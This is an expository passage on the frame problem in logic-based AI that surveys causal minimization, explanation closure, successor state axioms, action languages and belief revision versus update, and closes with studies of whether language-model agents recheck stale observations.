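A reader of the shooting story never considers that the gun might come unloaded because waiting doesn't unload guns. Two papers put knowledge of this kind directly into the axioms. Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, described the causal connections between actions and changes, and reported that simple forms of circumscription then solve the shooting problem. Baker and Ginsberg write such axioms like this:

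causes(load, loaded, true)
causes(shoot, alive, false)

A loaded gun is a precondition for shooting to have its effect. Under a general law, a fluent changes only if the action that takes place causes the change. The logic then minimizes *causes*, so that an action has no effects beyond those the axioms require.

A model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait must contain causes(wait, loaded, false). In the original formulation, the unloading was offset because it made the shot harmless. But causes(shoot, alive, false) is a law about shooting rather than a record of one particular shot, so it is in every model whether Fred lives or dies. The unloading model therefore has an extra causal law with nothing to offset it, so it isn't minimal.

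In *Simple Causal Minimizations for Temporal Persistence and Projection*, Haugh (1987) tried two versions of causal minimization. Minimizing "potential causes" works for projection, but the persistence it gives differs significantly from the ordinary kind. Minimizing "determined causes" gives the results people ordinarily expect from persistence. Haugh showed that neither version needs a special minimization technique, and that causal minimization correctly handles some classes of stories on which chronological minimization fails. According to Baker and Ginsberg, the causal approaches get the murder mystery right because a shot from a loaded gun is the only explanation of Fred's death that needs no new causal law.

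The trouble comes from effects that nobody listed because they seemed to follow from others. Suppose a fluent "dead" is true exactly when "alive" is false. The shot makes "alive" false, so it should also make "dead" true, and in one minimal model it does. But Baker and Ginsberg found another minimal model in which *loading* the gun causes Fred to die, so he is already dead when the shot comes and the shot doesn't have to cause "dead". They judged none of the remedies available in 1989 completely satisfactory. Their own method avoids the problem by deriving such side effects from the constraints on states.

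Minimizing causes can also rule out an outcome that should remain possible. In *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, Schubert (1990) describes a robot dropping an object that may or may not be fragile. The axioms state that a fragile object breaks when the robot drops it, so this one might break. Schubert argues that both McCarthy's minimization of abnormality and Lifschitz's minimization of causes would imply that the object doesn't break, and therefore that it wasn't fragile.

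### Listing every way a fact can change

Schubert preferred to write down the possible causes of each change and use ordinary deduction. The idea came from Andrew Haas, who proposed axioms such as the following in 1987, here with do(a, s) for the situation that results from action a in situation s:

holding(R, x, s) ∧ ¬holding(R, x, do(a, s)) → a = putdown(R, x) ∨ a = drop(R, x)

If robot R stops holding x, the action was either putting x down or dropping it. Walking is neither of these, so a robot that has only walked still holds x. Schubert named such statements *explanation closure* axioms, because each one lists all the possible explanations of a type of change. The one for the gun, in a world where only unloading makes it unloaded, is

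Loaded(s) ∧ ¬Loaded(do(a, s)) → a = unload

Waiting is not unloading, so the gun is loaded after the wait. This is a deduction from the axioms, and no default is involved.

Explanation closure takes far fewer axioms than the frame axioms did, because many actions leave a given fact unchanged and only a few can change it. The world of 100 fluents that needed 4,900 frame axioms needs at most 200 explanation closure axioms, one for each fluent becoming true and one for each becoming false. Schubert argued more generally that the list of these axioms is about as long as the list of effects, which somebody has to write anyway.

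Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, combined effects and explanations in a single formula for each fluent. A *successor state axiom* gives the exact conditions under which a fluent is true after any action. Its general form is

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺ stands for the conditions under which action a makes F true, and γ⁻ for those under which it makes F false. So F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true before and the action didn't make it false. The shooting story needs two such axioms:

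Loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload)
Alive(do(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

We also need the premise that load, wait, shoot and unload are four different actions. The story then runs as follows.

| Situation | Loaded? | Alive? |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ = do(load, S₀) | Yes: the action is load | Yes: alive before, and load is not shoot |
| S₂ = do(wait, S₁) | Yes: loaded before, and wait is not unload | Yes: alive before, and wait is not shoot |
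| S₃ = do(shoot, S₂) | Yes: loaded before, and shoot is not unload | No: the action is shoot, and the gun was loaded |

The history in which the gun is loaded in S₁ but not in S₂ is no longer a model, because it contradicts the axiom for Loaded. The gun remains loaded after the shot, as in Hanks and McDermott's version, but adding "and a ≠ shoot" to the last condition on Loaded would correct that.

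Even reasoning backwards is safe with these axioms. To find out whether Fred is alive in S₃, we can replace the question with one about S₂, and that with one about S₁:

Alive(S₃) ↔ Alive(S₂) ∧ ¬Loaded(S₂)
Loaded(S₂) ↔ Loaded(S₁)

The gun is loaded in S₁, so it is loaded in S₂, and Fred is not alive in S₃. The backward derivation from Hanks and McDermott's axioms went wrong because one of its steps assumed that the shot was normal. Here each step replaces a statement with an equivalent one about an earlier situation, so the order of the steps doesn't affect the answer. Reiter called this technique goal regression and proved a completeness result for it.

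Using fewer axioms does not necessarily reduce the amount of reasoning. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem, which concerns how much has to be written down, from the inferential one, which concerns the reasoning needed to carry unchanged facts forward. He says successor state axioms solve only the first. With 100 fluents, a program has to apply 100 axioms to compute the full state after each action, even if the action changed only two facts. Schubert had a partial answer, since explanation closure can justify the old "sleeping dog" strategy of updating only what changed, making it a sound deduction provided that the axioms are true.

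### Two lists that must be complete

Reiter's axioms can be produced mechanically from statements of effects, but only if those statements cover every way the fluent can change. Schubert thought this assumption too strong even for some simple worlds. When a robot goes to a table, it ends up next to the table, but it may also end up next to a nearby chair. Nobody can write an exact "if and only if" for being next to the chair without knowing the robot's path in detail. One can still write a one-way axiom: the robot comes to be next to the chair only if it goes to the chair or to something near it. That is often enough to prove that nothing changed. Schubert therefore kept effects and explanations in separate axioms.

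A complete list of possible causes isn't enough, however. One also has to know which of them occurred. This is easy to overlook, because the notation takes care of it. The expression

do(shoot, do(wait, do(load, S₀)))

names the outcome of three actions and leaves no room for a fourth. Brachman and Levesque (2005) list this among the limits of the situation calculus: it allows only known actions, with no hidden exogenous ones. Schubert's 1994 paper uses a logic with clock times instead, where someone has to say explicitly that nothing else happened. In his version the gunman, Joe, loads the gun between times 4 and 6, fires it between 10 and 12, and does nothing else. Schubert calls a statement of this kind *action closure*.

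Stating it separately helps in another of Sandewall's stories, the Russian turkey shoot, in which Joe spins the chamber of the gun between loading and firing. Because spinning is on the list of actions that can leave a gun unloaded, we can no longer prove that the turkey dies. This is the correct result, since nobody knows where the bullet ended up.

Schubert requires only practical certainty that the list of events is complete within a limited place and time. For example, someone in the room can usually see whether anybody touches the gun. In a story, the narrator is expected to mention it if somebody does. A person planning a shooting intends not to unload the gun first, and can try to keep others away from it.

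Schubert illustrates how much depends on this by adding a tautology to the story: "Between loading and firing, another action either did or did not take place." This is true of any story, but most people who hear it stop assuming that the gun stayed loaded. No reasonable logic would let a tautology cancel a conclusion, so Schubert infers that their confidence came from the conventions of storytelling, and that one should work out what a story conveys before asking what follows from it.

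### Rules that run in one direction

An *action language* is a small notation for effects whose definition already includes persistence. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz introduced the best-known early one, called A, in "Representing Action and Change by Logic Programs" (1993). The shooting story takes three lines:

initially alive
load causes loaded
shoot causes ¬alive if loaded

Waiting has no line, so it changes nothing. Gelfond and Lifschitz translated such descriptions into logic programs, whose rules work differently from the implications of classical logic. In a simplified program with numbered times, where the gun is loaded and Fred is alive at time 1, and someone fires at time 2, the important rules are:

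loaded(2) ← loaded(1), not ¬loaded(2)
¬alive(3) ← loaded(2)
alive(3) ← alive(2), not ¬alive(3)

Here "not" means that the program cannot derive what follows, which is called negation as failure. No rule leads to ¬loaded(2), so the gun is loaded at time 2. The middle rule then gives ¬alive(3), which blocks the last rule, and Fred is dead. To reach the unloading history, the program would have to infer from Fred's survival that the gun was unloaded. The classical shooting axiom allows that inference because an implication can be read in reverse (if Fred is not dead, the gun was not loaded), but a rule in a logic program can't be read that way.

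McCarthy suggested something similar in 1986, writing that one might have to attend to which side of the arrow a statement is on. The persistence rules in the program are also closely related to Reiter's frame default. Lifschitz credits logic programming and satisfiability solvers (programs that search for assignments that make a set of formulas true) with eventually showing that this default was not at fault and making it the basis of important applications. Baral and Gelfond (2005) report that negation as failure gives a simple solution for a broad class of changing domains, without the unintended models that early attempts with circumscription produced.

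Enrico Giunchiglia and Lifschitz later proposed another action language, C, and *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* extends it so that a fluent can take many values, such as an object's possible locations. Even with a convenient notation, someone must still list every effect. In language A, for example, an action has only the effects that are written down.

### Were the repairs made to fit the example?

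Chronological minimization supports Hanks and McDermott's complaint that people would choose an axiom to match conclusions they had already accepted. It gives the right answer for a story told from the beginning but an implausible one for the murder mystery, and the opposite preference doesn't solve the murder mystery either.

According to Baker and Ginsberg, Hanks and McDermott also objected to the causal accounts, because nonmonotonic logics were meant to let people state something like the frame axiom intuitively and the causal axioms did not seem intuitive to them. The charge of tailoring persisted to some extent. Shanahan's book covers explanation closure, successor state axioms and the language A in a chapter titled "Tailor-Made Techniques".

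The best defense of the causal accounts is that their extra information is useful outside the puzzle. Anyone who describes guns to a machine has to tell it that shooting can kill, whatever theory of defaults they hold. Causal axioms also do fairly well by Hanks and McDermott's own test, which is whether an axiom leads to correct conclusions that nobody had foreseen. The axioms used to predict Fred's death from a loaded gun can also be used to infer from his death that the gun was loaded.

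Schubert made a similar case for explanation closure. He agreed with Hanks and McDermott that finding the right circumscription requires already knowing which model one wants, and suggested that one might as well state that preference directly. People seem to have the necessary lists of possible causes at hand. For example, if the grass is wet, then it rained, the sprinkler was on, dew formed, or snow melted. Programs that understand stories also need such lists to work out what a character must have done.

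Schubert answered the objection that a new way of wetting grass would make the list false by saying that statements of effects are just as fragile. Most versions of the Yale story include the axiom that firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him, although guns jam and people miss. It is odd to accept that axiom but reject "only unloading unloads the gun" as too simple.

This defends the repairs as descriptions of the world, but it gives up part of McCarthy's original plan. The repairs that handle the most stories rely on the description of each domain for much of what he had intended one general axiom to provide, so somebody has to know what can change what in each domain.

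Progress was also slower than the quick repairs of 1986 suggested. Baker and Ginsberg wrote in 1989 that later analysis, mostly "over coffee tables", had found technical flaws in most of the proposed solutions. In 1991 Sandewall, quoted by Schubert, judged that the situation was "only marginally different" from 1986 and that most of the popular approaches failed on his test stories. Schubert's combination of explanation closure and action closure handled nearly all of those stories by plain deduction.

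Schubert could not solve one problem by deduction as it was stated. In that problem, a car will start unless there is a potato in its tailpipe, which is very unlikely, but nobody has checked. He could prove that the car starts only by assuming that the tailpipe was clear at first and that nobody plugged it afterwards. For the original version, he used probability. If the tailpipe is clear more than 99 percent of the time, the car starts with a probability of more than 0.99.

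## What do these logics conclude when something has changed unseen?

In the Yale shooting problem, the reasoner knows the starting situation and every event that follows, and has to predict the result. Hanks and McDermott called this temporal projection. They called the opposite task temporal explanation, in which someone comes back to find that things have changed and has to work out what happened. Baker and Ginsberg doubted that practical problems would separate neatly into the two kinds. An agent with a stale belief has to do both. It predicts from an old observation until it gets a new one, and then has to explain the difference.

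### The stolen car

Kautz ended his paper on persistence with a problem his method gets wrong. He leaves his car in the parking lot in the morning and, sitting in his office, infers that it is still there. Later he looks out the window and sees that the car is gone. A thief could have taken it five minutes after he parked, and he has no reason to think it vanished five seconds before he looked.

An example with four moments shows the error. The owner parks the car in the lot at moment 1, nobody looks at moments 2 and 3, and at moment 4 the owner looks out and the car is gone. "The car is in the lot" must therefore have become false at moment 2, 3 or 4.

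| History | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early theft | there | gone | gone | gone |
| Middle theft | there | there | gone | gone |
| Late theft | there | there | there | gone |

Chronological minimization, the preference for exceptions that come as late as possible, selects the late theft. Each of the other two histories contains a change before moment 4 that the late history lacks, so the late history is strictly better than both. The reasoner concludes that the car was still there at moment 3. The inferred time of the theft therefore depends on the interval chosen between moments. It falls within the last hour if the moments are an hour apart, but within the last second if they are a second apart.

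The other two methods disagree here, as they did about the appointment that was at the café at nine but not at eleven. Reiter's frame default also keeps the car in the lot until moment 3. Ordinary circumscription does better because it counts all three histories as minimal. Leaving several histories open spoiled the prediction in the Yale story, but it is correct here. It implies only that the car disappeared at some point after moment 1, which is all the owner is entitled to believe.

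The date assigned to an unseen change can affect who is blamed for it. Suppose one guard watches the lot until moment 3 and a second guard then takes over. Chronological minimization implies that the change happened during the second guard's shift, even though there is no evidence about either guard.

Before the owner looks, all three methods imply that the car is still in the lot. If the thief came early, that belief is outdated, and the owner is like the assistant that still has the appointment at the café. The methods differ only in what they conclude after he looks. The theft really happened, unlike the unloading in the Yale story, and the mistake is giving it a date the evidence doesn't support.

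### The murder mystery

Baker and Ginsberg describe their murder mystery, often called the Stanford murder mystery, as similar to an example of Kautz's. Fred is alive in S₀. A shot from a gun that may or may not be loaded leads to S₁, and a wait then leads to S₂, where he is dead. Chronological minimization concludes that Fred died during the wait and not from the shot, just as it places the theft in Kautz's example at the last possible moment.

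Successor state axioms, which give the exact conditions under which a fact is true after any action, handle this story well. Working backwards as in the Yale problem, the axiom for Alive gives:

Alive(S₂) ↔ Alive(S₁)
Alive(S₁) ↔ Alive(S₀) ∧ ¬Loaded(S₀)

The first line holds because waiting is not shooting. Fred is dead in S₂, so by the first line he was already dead in S₁. He was alive in S₀, so by the second line the gun was loaded. Deduction alone settles both the time of death and the state of the gun, without any preference for early or late changes.

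It works because the story includes every event. The reasoner doesn't know a fact about the starting situation, and only one value of that fact fits the outcome. The owner of the stolen car knows the starting situation but doesn't know about an event, the theft.

### A theft that the axioms leave no room for

Suppose that the axioms for the car list parking as the only action that affects whether it is in the lot:

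InLot(do(a, s)) ↔ a = park ∨ InLot(s)

The owner parks, which leads to S₁, and then waits three times, which leads to S₂, S₃ and S₄. The car is in the lot in S₁, and in each later situation it is there if and only if it was there in the one before. The theory therefore implies InLot(S₄). The owner then looks out of the window, sees that the car is gone, and adds ¬InLot(S₄) to the theory.

The theory is now inconsistent. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so the theory implies that the thief came early, that the thief came late and that there was no thief. The new observation cannot cancel the old conclusion, although it could in default reasoning.

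Adding an action called "steal" to the axiom is not enough by itself:

InLot(do(a, s)) ↔ a = park ∨ (InLot(s) ∧ a ≠ steal)

The contradiction remains, because the description of S₄ still states that three waits, and nothing else, followed the parking. A theft is an exogenous event, and the description has to leave room for one. We can do this by letting e₁, e₂ and e₃ stand for whatever happened in the three intervals:

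S₂ = do(e₁, S₁)
S₃ = do(e₂, S₂)
S₄ = do(e₃, S₃)

Each of the three is either "wait" or "steal", and nobody can steal the car unless it is in the lot. The observation ¬InLot(S₄) now implies

e₁ = steal ∨ e₂ = steal ∨ e₃ = steal

We can again conclude that the car was in the lot when the owner left it, that somebody stole it exactly once, and that if it was still there at moment 3, it was there at moment 2. We can't tell whether it was there at either of those moments. If the axioms also allow a tow truck to take the car, we can't tell how it disappeared either, and there are six possible histories instead of three.

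Avoiding the contradiction this way leaves the owner unable to predict anything before he looks. The theory doesn't imply that the car is in the lot at moment 2, since e₁ might be a theft. Schubert's action closure would restore the prediction by stating that nothing else happened, but that statement is false in this story, and adding it brings the contradiction back.

The theory still needs a default assumption that no exogenous events occurred beyond those the observations require, with sets of events compared by inclusion. Before the owner looks, the smallest set is empty, so the car is in the lot. After he looks, every minimal history contains one theft, which could have happened at any of the three possible times. The same default gives the right answer in the Yale story even if the axioms allow a stranger to unload the gun. A history without a stranger is consistent with the story,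 so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. This brings default reasoning back into a theory that otherwise needs only deduction, but the default is now used to infer which events occurred, while the axioms determine their effects.

*Abduction* is reasoning from an observation to events that would explain it. A program file on the website of SWI-Prolog, a logic programming system, lists the stolen car problem under abduction, following Shanahan's book. *What Is Believed Is What Is Explained (Sometimes)* applies abduction to worlds described in the action language A. It translates the descriptions into logic programs with explicit times, which can then infer possible causes of newly added facts.

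### Revising a belief or updating it

The parking space might also be empty because the owner parked the car somewhere else this morning and has forgotten. In that case nothing has changed, and his belief was wrong from the start. Separate theories of belief change deal with these two situations.

*Belief revision* means using new information to correct one's picture of an unchanged world. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard account, known as AGM, in 1985. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* (1999), Friedman and Halpern trace belief revision to the philosophy of science, where the typical believer is a scientist whose theory changes while the laws of physics stay the same. *Belief update* means adjusting one's picture because the world itself has changed. It began with databases, where someone may enter that a table is now in Office 2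 when the database has it in Office 1. The natural conclusion is that somebody moved the table, and the old entry may have been correct before the move. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1991), Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that no single set of rules could serve both purposes, and they gave separate rules for update.

Both theories start from the set of worlds the agent considers possible, and both change as little as possible. Revision applies to the set as a whole. If the new information is true in some of those worlds, the agent keeps them and drops the rest. Update takes the worlds one by one, replaces each with the nearest world or worlds in which the new information is true, and combines the results.

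*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives an example in which the answers differ. An agent stands outside two rooms, A and B. Each room has a light that turns on when something moves inside and stays on until someone switches it off by hand. The agent believes that the lights are either both on or both off. It then learns, in one of two ways, that the light in room B is on.

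- *A camera in room B sends a picture, and the agent is certain that nobody has entered either room.* This calls for revision. The picture rules out the world in which both lights are off, so the light in room A must be on as well.
- *The agent sees a robot enter room B.* The robot would have triggered the light, and it cannot switch lights off. This calls for update. If both lights were on, they still are. If both were off, the light in B is now on and the one in A is still off. The agent no longer knows whether the lights match, and has learned nothing about room A.

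The two theories share most of their rules, but they treat the example differently because of one they don't share. AGM revision requires the agent to keep all its old beliefs whenever the new information is compatible with them. Katsuno and Mendelzon's update requires this only if the agent already believed the new information. "The light in B is on" is compatible with the agent's beliefs but isn't yet one of them, so revision has to preserve the belief that the lights match, and update doesn't. Bonanno takes the large overlap in rules as a sign that revision and update are closer than people usually say, with revision obeying stronger versions of the rules for update.

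When the owner looks out the window and sees an empty space, revision leads him to infer that he parked elsewhere, while update leads him to infer that the car was there and has since left. Friedman and Halpern ask how an agent can know which operation to apply. The rules for the two operations don't specify this.

### Update cannot go back

Friedman and Halpern show that update can handle stale beliefs badly, even though it was made for a changing world. Their example is a variation on Kautz's story that they credit to the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. At time 1 a woman parks her car in front of her house with a full tank. At time 2 she is indoors. At time 3 she comes out and finds the car where she left it, and at time 4 she notices that the tank is no longer full. Her husband has keys, so he may well have taken the car for a drive while she was inside.

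Update can't produce that explanation. At time 2 she observes nothing, and at time 3 she sees only what she already believed, so her beliefs don't change. When she reads the fuel gauge, her beliefs about the car are therefore the same as at time 1. Since update depends only on current beliefs, she has to react as if she had just parked. In Friedman and Halpern's model, she concludes that the fuel disappeared between times 3 and 4, for no known reason. A drive would have been an abnormal event at time 2, whereas the disappearing fuel is abnormal only at time 4, and the model, like chronological minimization, ranks histories as more plausible when their abnormal events come later.

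The two authors concede that their way of modelling update is partly responsible. Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory describes a single change and doesn't cover sequences, so some other model might satisfy the same rules and place the loss of fuel at a more sensible time. The two authors consider their own model the most straightforward reading of the theory, but would like to know of a natural model that avoids the problem.

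They also prove that if an agent's beliefs are correct before a change, and the observation carries sufficient information about the change, update leaves its beliefs correct. The information is sufficient when no world that fits the observation is closer to the old world than the real one is. A database whose users report each change in full may meet this condition, but the woman in the house does not, because she saw nothing of the drive.

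One reply is that update was never suited to the cases the critics raise. Lang argues in *Belief Update Revisited* that update is a special case of working out the effects of an action without any feedback. On this view, the input to update is what an event brought about, as when the agent sees the robot go into room B. A fuel gauge reading is not this kind of input. This narrows the claim for update considerably, since an agent with a stale belief usually sees the result of a change and not the event. Friedman and Halpern had already noted a similar proposal, to treat the input as an action of making something true, and reported that its proponents found the rules problematic under that reading.

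A more constructive answer is to include a time in each belief. Unlike "the car is in the lot", the belief "the car is in the lot at moment 2" cannot change from true to false. Pollock, in *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, builds his reasoning program OSCAR on this principle. Seeing something at a certain time gives the program a reason to believe that it was so at that time, though later evidence can defeat that reason. Seeing the car at moment 1 and an empty space at moment 4 therefore creates no conflict.

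With dated beliefs, an agent can use revision in a changing world and can revise what it believes about the past. Friedman and Halpern show that a model of update rewritten this way behaves very much like revision applied to whole histories. The agent starts with a ranking of histories by plausibility and discards those that its observations rule out. Update amounts to ranking histories as more plausible the later their changes occur, but the agent can use a different ranking. A woman who ranks "my husband took the car" above "the fuel vanished" will draw the right conclusion at time 4. Supplying the ranking is difficult because even a world with two states has uncountably many histories. Friedman and Halpern suggest simplifying it with a Markov assumption, under which the plausibility of the next change depends only on the present state.

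### Explanations built from events

Boutilier thought that people could judge how plausible an event is more easily than they could compare whole worlds. In *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update* (1994), the agent explains an observation by plausible events and then predicts what else those events would have caused. In *Generalized Update* (1995), the agent can also revise its earlier beliefs to explain the observation.

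He motivates this with a litmus test. A beaker contains either an acid or a base, and the agent dips in a strip of paper, which turns blue. Anyone would conclude that the beaker contains a base. But update must include a future for every world that the agent considered possible, including the one with acid. In that world, either the test failed or somebody switched the contents. An agent that only updates therefore can't rule out acid, which means it can't learn from its own test.

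In the 1995 model, an explanation has three parts: how things were before, what event occurred, and how the event turned out. Each part gets a number for how surprising it is, with 0 for what the agent expects. The agent adds the numbers and believes whatever follows from the explanations with the lowest total. In Boutilier's example, a woman believes she left her book on the patio (0), though she may have left it inside (1). Rain gets a 1 and the sprinkler a 2. Either would wet the grass, but only rain would wet the book, and only if the book is on the patio. She then sees that the grass is wet.

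| Where the book was | Event | Total | State of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| patio (0) | rain (1) | 1 | wet |
| patio (0) | sprinkler (2) | 2 | dry |
| inside (1) | rain (1) | 2 | dry |
| inside (1) | sprinkler (2) | 3 | dry |

Rain on the patio has the lowest total, so she believes that the book is wet. If someone tells her that the book is dry, that explanation is ruled out and two others tie at 2, so she no longer knows where she left it. Raising the sprinkler's rank to 3 breaks the tie, and she concludes that the book was inside all along, so a change in the weather has led her to revise her belief about the book's location, which never changed.

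This gives the owner of the missing car a way to choose between revision and update, so he doesn't have to decide beforehand which one the situation calls for. Suppose that having parked elsewhere has rank 2 and a theft has rank 3. If he finds the space empty, he concludes that he has probably forgotten where he parked. In a neighbourhood where theft has rank 1, he concludes instead that someone has stolen the car.

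Correcting beliefs about the past also affects predictions about the present. Boutilier imagines a warehouse agent that believes it is snowing on Route 1, based on yesterday's forecast, and so expects its trucks to be late. One truck arrives on time. If the best explanation is that it never snowed, the agent should expect the other trucks to be on time too.

The model can fail in the same way as the successor state axioms. If no event that the agent considers possible could have led to the observation, its beliefs become inconsistent. Boutilier prefers to fix this by giving every world some plausibility and allowing that nothing may have happened, so that the agent can always conclude that its earlier beliefs were wrong. If its car is stolen, an agent that doesn't know cars can be stolen will then conclude that it parked somewhere else, which is false but less harmful than a contradiction.

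His model covers one step at a time, and he left longer stories unsolved. He accepted Friedman and Halpern's point that the plausibility of a sequence may not follow from the plausibility of its steps. The stolen car needs three steps. If a theft is equally surprising in each interval, adding the surprise of the steps gives all three explanations the same total and leaves the date of the theft open, as it should. Addition would give the wrong result if, for example, one theft made another more likely.

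### If the agent never looks

All of these explanations begin when somebody notices that the car is gone. Without that observation, Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules leave the agent's beliefs unchanged. Friedman and Halpern represent the time indoors as an observation of something trivially true. The agent already believes it, so its beliefs stay the same however many times the step repeats.

Boutilier objects that this rule just assumes persistence. In his model, an agent's beliefs can change as time passes, without any observation, if the agent expects something to happen. An owner who knows that the city tows every car at six can conclude at seven, without looking, that his car is gone. But this helps only with changes the agent can foresee. If "nothing happens" has rank 0 in every interval and theft has rank 3, the car's absence has rank 3 after one interval and still has rank 3 after a thousand.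 A single theft is enough to explain the absence, and the other 999 intervals, in which nothing happens, add 0 to the rank. The owner is therefore as confident that his car is still there after a year as after a minute, whereas with probabilities his doubts could grow over time.

Pollock compares perception to sampling, because an agent sees small parts of the world at scattered times and has to infer the rest. For the parts it isn't watching, the persistence default is usually the best it has, and it keeps a false conclusion until it senses something that contradicts it. The theories of revision and update don't specify when the agent should look. As Friedman and Halpern point out, these theories treat the agent as a passive receiver of observations.

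Even looking may not reveal that something has changed. When the woman comes out at time 3, her husband has already brought the car back, and she sees it where she left it. Friedman and Halpern say her most reasonable belief is that it was there all along. She is wrong, and doesn't find out until she reads the fuel gauge.

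## Do language-model agents treat what they have not seen change as unchanged?

Like Kautz's car owner, a language-model agent has no fixed rule for when to recheck what it has observed. How it treats an old observation depends on its training and the text in its context, so the only way to find out is by experiment.

A clean experiment shows the agent a fact, changes that fact without telling the agent, and gives it a source where it could find the new value. Few tests do all three, and some that sound relevant measure something else.

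### Posing the frame problem in words

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, put the frame problem to 13 models in ordinary English. The model plays a city guide and receives a list of ten facts, including a broken-down car, a building that could collapse, train delays and mimosa in bloom. It has to pick out the facts that affect the route to the library and ignore the rest. The prompt then adds that the path near the café is closed and that the user wants to take a train to a museum afterwards. Each model answered five times, without examples, and could earn up to 60 points on six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the update. Several commercial models scored consistently high, while the small open models' scores varied a good deal.

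This tests whether a model can tell what is relevant, which is how the philosopher Daniel Dennett reinterpreted the frame problem. A good answer has to recognize that the train delays, which don't matter for the walk to the library, do matter for the new request for a train. The test hardly involves the problem McCarthy and Hayes had in mind, which was working out what an action leaves unchanged, because the guide performs no actions and the prompt describes every change. A model could therefore earn all 60 points and still act on outdated beliefs when a change isn't announced.

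### How old is too old?

Cheng and colleagues tested whether agents look again when people would want them to. Their dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations between a user and an agent in 76 settings, from airline baggage rules to intensive-care monitors. In each conversation, the agent has already looked something up with a tool, and the user ends with a question that the old result could answer. Each conversation has three versions, with different delays before the last question. The delays average three seconds, three minutes and three hours for a stock market order book, and three minutes, three days and three months for published regulations. For each version, at least five people chose whether the agent should call a tool again or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which these judges were confident.

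A model's score averages two rates:

score = ½ × (share of "call again" cases in which it called + share of "answer directly" cases in which it didn't)

A model that never calls again gets 0 percent on one rate and 100 percent on the other, for a score of 50 percent. A model that always calls again also scores 50 percent, and one that chooses at random scores 50 percent on average.

The 18 models did not do much better than that. Without timestamps on the messages, most scored close to 50 percent, and the best scored just above 55. With timestamps, none scored above 65. Telling the model how much time had passed, so that it didn't have to subtract timestamps, made no difference for most models and added at most four points for the rest.

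Without timestamps, the OpenAI and Qwen models mostly reused the old result, but Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B called a tool nearly every time. A score near 50 percent therefore doesn't show that a model assumes nothing has changed. Timestamps should have produced more calls where people wanted them and fewer elsewhere, but for most models they produced more calls in both cases. The passage of time had little influence on the models' choices, so some relied too much on old results and others repeated calls for no reason.

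Models called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, and the pattern held when Cheng and colleagues compared only conversations with similar delays. They suggest that models use the number of turns as a rough measure of how stale an observation is. This is a poor measure because a few minutes of quick messages can contain more turns than a conversation with a three-day gap.

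The models' written reasoning, where it was available, rarely mentioned time. Across six Qwen3 models, fewer than 4 percent of the reasoning texts included a timestamp, although earlier work had found that models do fairly well on explicit questions about time. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 61 percent of the needless calls contradicted the model's own reasoning, which had concluded in favour of a direct answer.

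A general reminder that time had passed and that the environment might change had little or no effect. A longer prompt, with rules and examples of when to call a tool again, helped o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Cheng and colleagues got better results by training models with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor responses people preferred over ones they rejected. All the open models they trained, each with at most 8 billion parameters, improved greatly, even in 26 settings left out of the training.

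These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, and they measure agreement with people's preferences. Nothing in the conversations changes, so an agent that reuses an old share price counts as wrong whether or not the price has moved. That is a reasonable standard for a decision made before anyone knows the new price, but it can't show how often such decisions lead to false beliefs.

Later work confirms that a small model can learn to use elapsed time when the task is narrow enough. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to choose among fixed actions, such as whether to refresh stored data, given a description of the situation and the elapsed time. With the time written in the prompt, the model chose correctly in 98.9 percent of cases. A version that received the time through a separate numerical channel reached 93 percent, but only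 about 51 percent on a family of usage-quota problems missing from its training. The tasks had definite rules, such as a lifetime after which stored data expires, whereas in TicToc the model has to judge how long a hotel's room rates stay current. Siavoshian and colleagues point out that ordinary program code is more reliable than a language model when such a rule exists.

### An appointment that has already passed

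In the newest study of elapsed time, *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most agents checked the clock. The researchers wrote conversations in Chinese in which a user books something for a fixed date, such as a medical check-up on 6 May. The record also contains instructions for preparing and a note that the user plans to rest tonight and continue tomorrow. The user later returns and asks how to plan the evening. If the user returns on 5 May, the assistant should help with the preparations. If the user returns on 5 June, the check-up date has passed, and the record doesn't show whether the user went.

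In this test, no one edits the record, but the fluent "the appointment is still to come" becomes false once the date passes. This change is foreseeable, like the towing at six o'clock. An agent can work it out from the recorded date and a clock, which was available as a tool. After the appointment date, the four models whose reasoning was visible called the clock in 105 of 112 conversations. A fifth model never called it.

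Even after checking the clock, agents often treated a past appointment as upcoming, doing so in 42 of 92 classifiable answers. Su and colleagues examined the reasoning behind 346 answers, including some from runs in which they had supplied the time themselves. In 342 of these, the agent stated in its reasoning that the date had passed, but in 116 of those 342, its final answer still treated the appointment as something to prepare for.

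How the information was presented made a large difference. In matched comparisons, putting the current date in the user's message cut errors from 71 to 28 out of 118. A note stating both dates and that the appointment had passed cut them from 73 to 0 out of 123. Four of the five models answered at least 69 of 70 direct date questions correctly, so the models could compare dates well enough, but they often failed to use the result in their advice.

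When the researchers put a clock reading in the context themselves, answers treated the appointment as upcoming more often after a longer absence, in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days. With the explicit note in place, 102 of 189 answers contained wording associated with a completed event, though that count includes hedged phrases. Some of these agents had stopped assuming without support that the appointment was still ahead, but now assumed, also without support, that the user had attended it.

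The error isn't universal. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it in 20 of 24 answers after a clock call, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21.

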